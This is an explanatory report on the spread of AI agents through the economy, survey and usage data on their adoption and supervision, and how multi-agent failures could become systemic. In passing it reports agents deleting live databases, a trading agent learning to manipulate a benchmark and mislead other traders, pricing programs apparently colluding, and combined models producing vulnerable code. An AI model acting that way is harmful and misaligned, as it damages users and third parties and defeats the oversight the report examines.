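# How fast AI agents are spreading through the economy, and when their systemic risks become practical

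## What counts as an agent, and what makes a risk systemic?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with memory and connections to outside software. Technology companies have stepped up their work on agents since 2023, and businesses now use them for jobs ranging from writing software to answering customers. Economists call a risk systemic when it threatens the working of a whole market or network, not only the firms that made the mistake, and agent failures may begin to pose such risks as agents spread. How soon that could happen depends partly on the pace of deployment, meaning the use of agents in real work rather than in tests and pilots, and partly on what they are allowed to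 do.

Suppose a tenant wants a landlord to repair a boiler. A chatbot can draft an email for the tenant to check and send, while an agent with an email tool can send it itself. The language model and the wording may be the same in both cases, but the tenant can correct a mistake in the draft in a minute, whereas a mistake in the sent email has already reached the landlord. Stein (2026) makes the same distinction in *How are AI agents used?*, where a language model on its own can recommend a share but an agent can buy it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one product can fall on either side depending on its settings. ChatGPT, for example, cannot open a user's Google Drive until the user gives it a tool for doing so.

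Older definitions are broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions, starting with the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. It defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Later definitions add planning or the pursuit of goals over an extended period, and all seven include some form of autonomy. European law has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission holds that the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them.

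Three properties bear on how much harm an agent can do, and Stein traces each to a different part of the system. *Autonomy* is the ability to carry out a task without further direction from a person or another system. It is largely a matter of configuration: Siri and Alexa stop for the user's input at most steps, whereas a programmer can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work through many steps from a single instruction. *Goal complexity* is the ability to pursue a broad aim by breaking it into steps and revising the plan along the way. "Answer this email" is a simple goal and "find me a new flat" is not, and whether an agent can manage the second depends on its underlying model and its memory. The *action space* is the set of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow it to take. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own list has efficacy and generality where Stein's has action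 space.)

Action spaces differ in kind as well as in size. Some tools only read or analyse data, while others change something outside the agent. Tools can also be narrow, like one that transfers a cryptocurrency through a single exchange, or general, like one that operates a computer's mouse and can do most of what a person at the desk could. Stein argues that tools are worth watching because they determine whether an agent's misbehaviour does any damage, while the model determines how prone the agent is to misbehave. Agents in real use have deleted live databases because their tools allowed it. Deletions without a backup are irreversible, as are settled payments.

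### From separate errors to systemic risk

The usual definition of systemic risk came out of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board set it out in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which they wrote for the G20 governments. The guidance defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. A fall in share prices that leaves investors poorer does not qualify unless it also interrupts lending, payments or some other financial service. Systemic risk involves what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Each bank weighs its own risks against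 its own returns and has little reason to consider what its failure would do to everyone else. The same reasoning applies to any market, network or service on which many people depend.

Errors can be numerous without being systemic. Imagine a thousand companies whose agents pay suppliers. Over a year, each agent pays one invoice twice, on different days and for different reasons. Only some suppliers refund the money, and the total loss may be large, but the payment system keeps working. Now imagine a hundred companies whose agents manage spare cash and all run on the same model. When a false report about a bank appears, the agents all process it in the same way and move their companies' deposits elsewhere within minutes. The bank has lent out most of that money and cannot repay it all at once, and other depositors hear of the withdrawals and join in. Stein calls this possibility "agent bank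 runs". Whether a hundred withdrawals would cause the bank or the wider financial system to fail depends on how much of the bank's funding they make up and whether other banks could take over its work. Each agent may have done what its owner would have wanted, so the harm to others is again an externality.

The hundred cash agents also form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists attributes of agents drawn from 21 scholarly works, including the ability to coordinate with other agents. The definition used here does not require coordination. The cash agents exchange no messages, but they affect one another because each withdrawal leaves less for the next.

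In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a problem can become systemic. The first is through connections between institutions. In the simplest case, institutions form a chain, and a default by one passes losses to everyone further down, which is called a cascade. The second is through a shared hazard, which can cause correlated failure even among victims with no connections to each other. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows devices. None of them had infected another, and each needed repair by hand.

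The EU's AI Act uses the term differently. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and to harms that can spread at scale from them, whether or not any agents interact. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, uses the term even more loosely. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, gives labour-market risks as its example of systemic risk.

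### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers, is the most complete catalogue of what can go wrong among agents. It leaves out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system and sorts the rest into three failure modes, according to whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

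*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In simulated traffic together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the experiment shows how badly incompatible conventions can turn out, but not how often they will occur.

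*Conflict* arises when agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This can happen even when no agent is hostile and each serves its owner faithfully. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

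*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, typically at the expense of a third party. German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. This evidence comes from a real market, although the software was much simpler than today's agents.

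Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, conditions that can cause any of these failures largely regardless of the agents' goals. The categories overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know what others do not, and may gain by hiding or faking it | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders |
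| Network effects | Links between agents turn small local changes into large general ones | GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles; correct answers to factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with harmful traits | In a game where later generations inherited successful strategies, cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined from about 70%, while Claude agents stayed at 80–90% |
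| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | In the 2010 flash crash US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes; trading algorithms did not cause the fall but contributed to it |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the leadership could no longer order it |
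| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the number, variety or connections of agents | Single models produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts; a capable model with safeguards and a weaker one without them, used together, did so in 43% |

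The evidence under these headings is uneven. Of the report's 13 case studies, seven come from earlier research, three are the team's own experiments, and three are historical events (the petrol stations, the flash crash and the automated weapons), none of which involved a language model. The team knew of no case of emergent agency among advanced agents, and they call their discussion of it speculative.

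Not everything in the catalogue is systemic. Two cars that block an ambulance have failed to coordinate, but the harm is limited to one street. Network effects and destabilising dynamics are closest to what the economists mean by systemic, because they concern how a failure spreads and grows. Hammond and colleagues also include under network effects the danger that many agents share one underlying model and therefore its flaws.

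### What the timing depends on

When AI agents will become a danger depends partly on how many are doing real work, because more agents means more places for something to go wrong. It also depends on what they may do unsupervised, since a million agents that only read documents could do less damage than a few thousand with access to bank accounts. Records of use can partly measure this combination of action space and autonomy. If a person must approve every payment, an arrangement known as a human in the loop, a bad instruction can reach many agents without moving any money, provided that the people approving have time to check.

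A third part is how connected and how similar agents are, and these call for different remedies. Cutting connections or limiting what passes along them can contain a cascade, but it does nothing about a flaw in a model that unconnected agents share. The remedy for that is to use a variety of models. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers, and that a flaw in a common model could cause them all to fail at the same time. Because of these connections and similarities, risk need not grow in proportion to the number of agents, which the mathematics of cascades and correlation makes precise.

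Another factor is how quickly people can intervene. The flash crash was over in a quarter of an hour. In 2003 an American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to overrule it and, as Hammond and colleagues recount, chose to trust it. Human oversight therefore helps only to the extent that people have the time and willingness to object. Intervention also includes repair, as CrowdStrike's customers found. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities agreed by an international group of AI researchers, reports good progress on ways of identifying agents but less on detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. Most tools for monitoring agents while they run still cover only individual systems, so a failure spread across many organisations would be hard to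 see.

### Three meanings of "practical"

People who disagree about whether the systemic risks of agents are practical yet may be applying different tests. The least demanding test is whether a risk is worth researching, which requires only a plausible mechanism. Hammond and colleagues could therefore write in February 2025 that "we urgently need to evaluate" multi-agent risks, even though the Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The Singapore priorities also fall under this test.

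A risk is worth supervising when it gives an authority reason to assign staff and impose duties. The authority needs evidence of exposure, such as evidence that agents have tools for moving money and that important firms use those agents, but it doesn't need a disaster. The 2009 guidance for the G20 was written mainly for normal times, so that authorities could strengthen the system before a shock. Stein tracked agents' financial transaction tools as part of a trial monitoring project with the British government's financial authorities, and Cecchetti and colleagues already recommend stronger circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices move too far.

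In the most demanding sense, a risk is practical only when it is already causing harm. Single agents have met this test by deleting databases and exposing the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. Stein judged in March 2026 that harms from large-scale deployment "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Whether the German petrol stations are a counterexample depends on the definition. Drivers paid more because of how pricing programs responded to one another, and the G20 guidance counts a sharp rise in the cost of a service as a disruption. But a 28% rise in the seller's margin is a far smaller rise in the price at the pump, and the stations never stopped selling fuel.

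## How many firms and workers use agents?

Nobody has counted the agents doing real work, so the closest substitute is surveys of firms and workers. Most of these cover artificial intelligence in general, so a company whose staff tidy up letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets an agent pay its bills. Their results also vary widely, with American estimates of AI use at the end of 2025 ranging from 18% to 78%. A few surveys cover agents specifically, but their respondents are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

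### Surveys that ask about agents

The most detailed survey comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. They asked how extensively each person's organisation was using agents in each of eleven business functions. They defined an agent as a system that runs on a foundation model, such as a large language model, acts in the real world, and is "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow".

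Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means that use has moved past pilots into regular operation in at least part of the organisation. The share among smaller organisations hardly changed, at 22%. Another 33% of the large organisations and 37% of the smaller ones were piloting agents or experimenting with them. If these are also counted as users, the same survey puts agent use at 73% of large organisations.

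Organisations that are scaling agents do so in only part of their work. Some 12% of organisations were scaling them in IT, the highest share for any function, followed by 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing had the lowest share, at 3%. Adding up the shares for all eleven functions suggests that an organisation scaling agents does so in roughly three of them on average. Tinkoff and colleagues asked separately about software coding agents, which about two in ten organisations were scaling (31% of the large ones).

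Cost already limits some of this use. One in five respondents at organisations that use AI said operating costs had constrained that use. The share ranged from 25% in technology to 12% in consumer goods and retail. These costs include paying for tokens, the small units of text in which providers measure a model's work. The price of a token has fallen, but companies' consumption has risen faster. About one in ten respondents said costs had limited their use of agents in particular. At the companies that get the most out of AI, 18% had held back their use of coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% elsewhere.

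The rise from 27% to 40% is too large to be due to chance, since 595 respondents came from large organisations. The level is less certain. About 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of the world's businesses. Tinkoff and colleagues weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, but that doesn't correct for firm size or for the likelihood that people interested in AI were more willing to answer the survey. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know more about their company's plans than about what its staff run.

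In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American owners who had completed its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, more than three times the rate among American firms generally. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% of AI users used agents, but it is unclear whether that figure covers all owners or only rural ones. Some owners may also have agents without realising it. More than half of AI users relied on AI features in software they already had, and one of the examples given is QuickBooks AI Agents, part of an accounting program.

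### The Census Bureau's count of AI users

The US Census Bureau has a much better sample but doesn't ask about agents. It divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of about 200,000, surveys a different group every two weeks and receives around 20,000 replies each time. The closest term in the questionnaire for its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) is "virtual agents", which is listed with voice recognition among the examples of AI.

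Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that the share answering yes to the old question had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10%. In the first survey with the new question, 17.3% answered yes. At the old rate of growth, two months would have added less than a point, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. The proportional increase was largest in manufacturing, at 159%, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office and not on the production line.

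The old question also gave a misleading picture of the trend. In the summer of 2025, the share of the largest firms answering yes fell from about 14% to 12%, and the investment company Apollo published a chart of AI adoption "trending down". Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Under the broader question, the average for firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 41% by October. Among firms with fewer than five employees, it was 23%.

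The latest figure for all firms is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's results. The bureau had changed its wording again in October, after a presidential order in September told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new name, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and yes answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The fall in yes answers probably means little, because the proportion saying yes among firms that gave a definite answer rose slightly, from 27% to 28%.

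Between November 2025 and January 2026, the bureau added more detailed questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the Census working paper on the results, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of workers. Among the firms using AI, 57% applied it in three or fewer of fifteen business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Employees used AI for some of their work in 23% of all firms. This share is higher than 18% partly because staff sometimes start using AI before their employer does.

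### Why the estimates run from 18% to 78%

Allen compared the Census result with two other American surveys from late 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, individuals answer questions about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. The table also includes the employment-weighted figure from the Census supplement.

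| Survey | Who answered | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | Businesses of all sizes | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
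| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Part of the gap comes from counting firms in one case and workers in the other. Imagine ten firms, one with 910 employees and nine with ten each. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. If 400 people at that firm use it themselves, the rate among workers is 40%. Employment in the American economy is similarly concentrated. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

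Allen thinks these differences in who is sampled and what is counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. The Census supplement casts some doubt on this. When the bureau weighted its answers by employment, the result rose from 18% to 32%. That increase covers only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest estimates, so something else must account for much of the rest.

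One possible explanation is that respondents differ on how much use counts as using AI. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think the question refers to substantial use, because for years it was narrower. Executives seem to answer yes even when very little of their firm's work depends on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the Atlanta survey and similar ones in Britain, Germany and Australia, covers nearly 6,000 executives and found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

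Survey results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are best placed to know what their firm does, and about one in ten Census respondents could not answer the question. But executives may feel pressure to report that they are using AI to cut costs, which would inflate the figure, though nobody has measured by how much.

Data from companies that sell to businesses don't depend on respondents' memories, but they cover only those companies' customers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month, even a single subscription. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the September 2026 figure at 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes this as more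 than half of "all businesses". That overstates the result, because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. The Census figure at the end of that month was 24.6%.

OpenAI's records illustrate how quickly AI use can grow with few agents involved. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the chatbot version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Its text output for them, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organisations that had joined by June 2025 grew about fourfold, so new customers explain only part of the increase. Nearly all the output came from ordinary chat and other non-agentic products. All the researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, and the data leave out rival products and staff who use personal accounts.

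### What workers hand over to AI

Surveys of workers give a closer picture of day-to-day AI use. By May 2026, 52% of American employees used AI at work, according to a Gallup poll cited in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

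For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults from 10 to 19 July 2026, recruiting them through randomly selected addresses. The survey covered ten common work tasks. One in five respondents said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1% of respondents.

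This is good evidence that AI is taking over work from people, but handing a task to AI does not require an agent. Someone who used to ask a colleague to summarise reports can now paste them into a chatbot. A programmer may also use a coding agent for work that nobody else ever did, and would not be counted in the 20%. Most AI use in the poll also covered only part of a task. Even in software design, where AI went furthest, only 10% of the workers who do such work left most or all of it to AI. Workers kept two-thirds of AI outputs with minor changes or none, which suggests they often check lightly, though it could equally mean the outputs were good.

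### A range for agent use

None of these surveys gives a representative figure for agents. But any firm that uses agents uses AI, so the Census figure of 25% for AI use is a reasonable ceiling for agent use among all American firms. It could be too low only if many firms have agents they don't know about or don't think of as AI.

A rough estimate within that ceiling is the Census figure multiplied by the proportion of AI users who also use agents. That proportion was 18% in the Goldman Sachs survey and about a third in McKinsey's, where nearly nine in ten organisations used AI and about 29% of organisations, large and small combined, were scaling agents. This implies that between 5% and 8% of American firms use agents. Both samples over-represent enthusiasts, which would make the estimate too high, while agents hidden in ordinary software would make it too low. The most defensible range for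 late 2026 is therefore 5% to 10%.

For large companies the range is higher and wider, at roughly 20% to 40%. The upper end is McKinsey's own figure, which looks too high because the Census Bureau finds that only 41% of American firms with at least 250 employees use AI of any kind. The lower end comes from assuming that a little under half of those AI-using firms have begun scaling agents, as in McKinsey's sample of large organisations. There is no comparable basis for estimating the share of workers who use agents.

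All these percentages are shares of firms, and none of the surveys counts the agents each firm runs. A bakery with one agent that takes telephone orders counts the same as a bank with ten thousand agents. The bank could run ten times as many, or let its existing agents move money, without changing any figure in this section. AI companies' usage records provide more information about how many agents are running and what they are allowed to do, but each company's records cover only its own products.

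## What do agents do, and how closely are they supervised?

Usage records, which log each request or download as it happens, give a more detailed picture of agents than surveys do. Three studies from the first half of 2026 draw on them. OpenAI measured how much people use its agent, and Anthropic examined agents' individual actions and whether a person was involved. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracked the tools developers download for their agents.

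### How much work goes to agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, a programming agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 and that people now also use for reports, spreadsheets and other office work. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The paper also compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT among people with personal accounts, staff at organisations with business accounts, and OpenAI's employees. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The table gives the results for June 2026.

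| Group | Active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex | Codex users who never ran two tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

The share of organisational users was just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The token shares are much higher than the user shares because Codex users use it heavily. Among engineers at organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output but 26.8% of the average engineer's output. The first figure gives heavy users more weight, as employment-weighting does with large firms, while the second counts every engineer equally.

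The 63.3% figure for organisations also seems to contradict Chatterji and colleagues, who found that nearly all of ChatGPT Enterprise's output came from ordinary chat. Their data ended in March and covered only large customers, which probably explains part of the difference.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of action. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool. A turn is one request and the work that follows from it. Some Codex use is therefore plain conversation, and because ChatGPT has many more users, it may account for more tool use in total, though much of that is probably web searches.

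People have been giving Codex longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the share was 25.6%. A language model estimated these times for a 0.1% sample of individual accounts, all of which had let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI advises treating the estimates as "directional rather than exact" (*How agents are transforming work*, 2026). The share would also rise if people made more requests, and a request for a day's work does not mean Codex completed it.

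Most Codex users outside OpenAI run one task at a time, and most of the others never run more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6% of Codex users ran five or more at once at some point in a week. The median employee there had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, but an employee at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents running in parallel. If that employee worked an eight-hour day, they would have nearly nine hours of agent activity to check for every hour of work.

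Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as a preview of what happens when agents are cheap, familiar and backed by management. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January 2026. Codex produced about 20% of their output by early April and about 75% within another month, while the company was running training sessions. This is good evidence that an office can change its habits quickly under very favourable conditions, but those conditions are unusual because few employers build the product their staff are adopting.

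The technology news site The Next Web points out that every figure in the study comes from a company with a financial interest in Codex. The data also leave out rival agents. Johnston and colleagues measured how much work people delegated, but not what the agents changed or who approved the changes, and this gap matters more for judging risk.

OpenAI's later *Enterprise signals* puts Codex's share of enterprise output at 64% in June, about the same as in the study, but its figures suggest that heavy use is becoming more concentrated. The tenth of firms with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. The number of legal staff using Codex each week had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold for engineers, but from a tiny base. In June, the average legal worker at an outside organisation still got only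 1.9% of their output from it.

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The figure was over 35 million by the end of September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The later figure includes users of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, so the increase doesn't measure Codex's growth. The 35 million is equivalent to about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

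### What their tools allow

Stein studied the tools that developers publish for agents. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as tools for searching a database or sending email. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and used a language model to sort them by whether they read data, analyse it or take actions. Fourteen experts who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time.

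Tools that let agents take actions rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the later growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to regulate than narrow tools, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read a news page or empty a bank account. Servers for software and IT work made up 90% of server downloads. Servers for business management, finance and customer service made up 5%, though they provided 18% of the published tools.

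The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This figure counts every published server equally, however much it is used. Finance had far more tools for high-stakes work than Stein's overall pattern predicted, but in medicine the public tools typically handled lower-stakes jobs such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions.

Download counts also don't measure how often agents act. Installing an email server once counts as one download, whether the developer never uses it or a company's agent sends ten thousand emails through it. Automatic set-up of new machines can add many downloads without any new use, while agents can use servers hosted online without downloading anything. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers and none for individual tools, so he counted each download as one use of every tool on the server.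 The 65% therefore describes what downloaded tools could do, and the share of agents' actual operations that change something could be much lower. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The software figure has somewhat stronger support. IT tools accounted for 80% of use on Smithery, a registry that records server use as well as installations.

In March 2026, Stein judged structural risks "mostly theoretical" based on a review of earlier research rather than download counts, which could neither confirm nor refute that judgement. The risks in question are harms from agents replacing human operators on a large scale, such as emergency lines flooded with automated calls. Stein does not say how concentrated agents' money transfers would have to be before a cascade became possible.

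As general-purpose tools spread, it gets harder to tell from a list of tools what work agents do. Stein therefore suggested tracking skills, files of written instructions for particular jobs. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) did this with files that programmers and others had shared on GitHub, a website for publishing code. From 3.8 million files collected in July 2026, they kept 887,568 distinct English descriptions of work. They then used a language model to measure how close in meaning each description was to each of 17,951 tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skills, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

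Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041, with roofers and dental hygienists also near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher among those that usually require a bachelor's degree or less, but lower among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have enough control over their jobs to put off automating them.

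These scores reflect the content of published skills more than who delegates work to agents. A programmer may have written the skill for reviewing contracts, and no lawyer may ever have run it. Industrial production managers rank slightly above web developers, which is hard to believe if the scores measure agent use. The scores correlate only weakly (0.26) with a measure of the work people do with Anthropic's model Claude, and more strongly (0.56) with an estimate of which tasks AI could learn to do.

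### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more direct evidence of what agents do. It analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message) from customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models. Claude read each call in context and judged what it did and whether anyone was supervising. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

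The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review results later, where Anthropic can't see them do it. Being involved "in some way" also doesn't require anyone to have approved the action.

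The 73% figure is the share of calls that had supervision, not the share of agents or companies. An agent that edits a file 500 times is 500 times as likely to enter the sample as one that makes a single payment, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Some of the most alarming calls, including apparent thefts of data, were probably security tests. Supervision was less common on harder tasks, with a person involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

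The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible comes to about 8,000 in the sample alone. At the same rate, a provider whose agents made a billion calls a day would have eight million irreversible ones daily. If irreversible actions occurred at random, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice they are concentrated in certain kinds of work, because an agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that edits code may never send any. Many are probably harmless, since most emails never need to be retracted.

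Risk depends more on how many irreversible actions nobody supervised, which can't be calculated from these two percentages alone. If people supervised irreversible actions at the same rate as all others, about 2,200 in every million calls would be both irreversible and unsupervised. The true number would be lower if companies reserve human approval for the actions that matter most, as they have good reason to do.

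### How much longer agents could run

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. Half of all turns there ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, possibly because new users brought different work.

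The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that users were learning to trust the agent with more, and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". As further evidence, it cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

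The two times are not comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, because an agent might finish a five-hour human task in twenty minutes. A 50% chance of failure is also a good reason to keep checking. Data from Anthropic's own staff are somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention can therefore go with better results, at least among expert users. This makes an overhang plausible, but nobody has measured its size. If it is large, a change in habits or default settings could increase autonomy quickly without any new model.

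### From approving actions to stepping in

In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing. Watching for problems works well for code, which people can test and restore, but less well for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

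Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to around ten actions on average. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person present. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably the least supervised.

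In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, replacing user approval of each action in new sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In late October, Anthropic began extending the arrangement to most of its other Claude apps. Before the August change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

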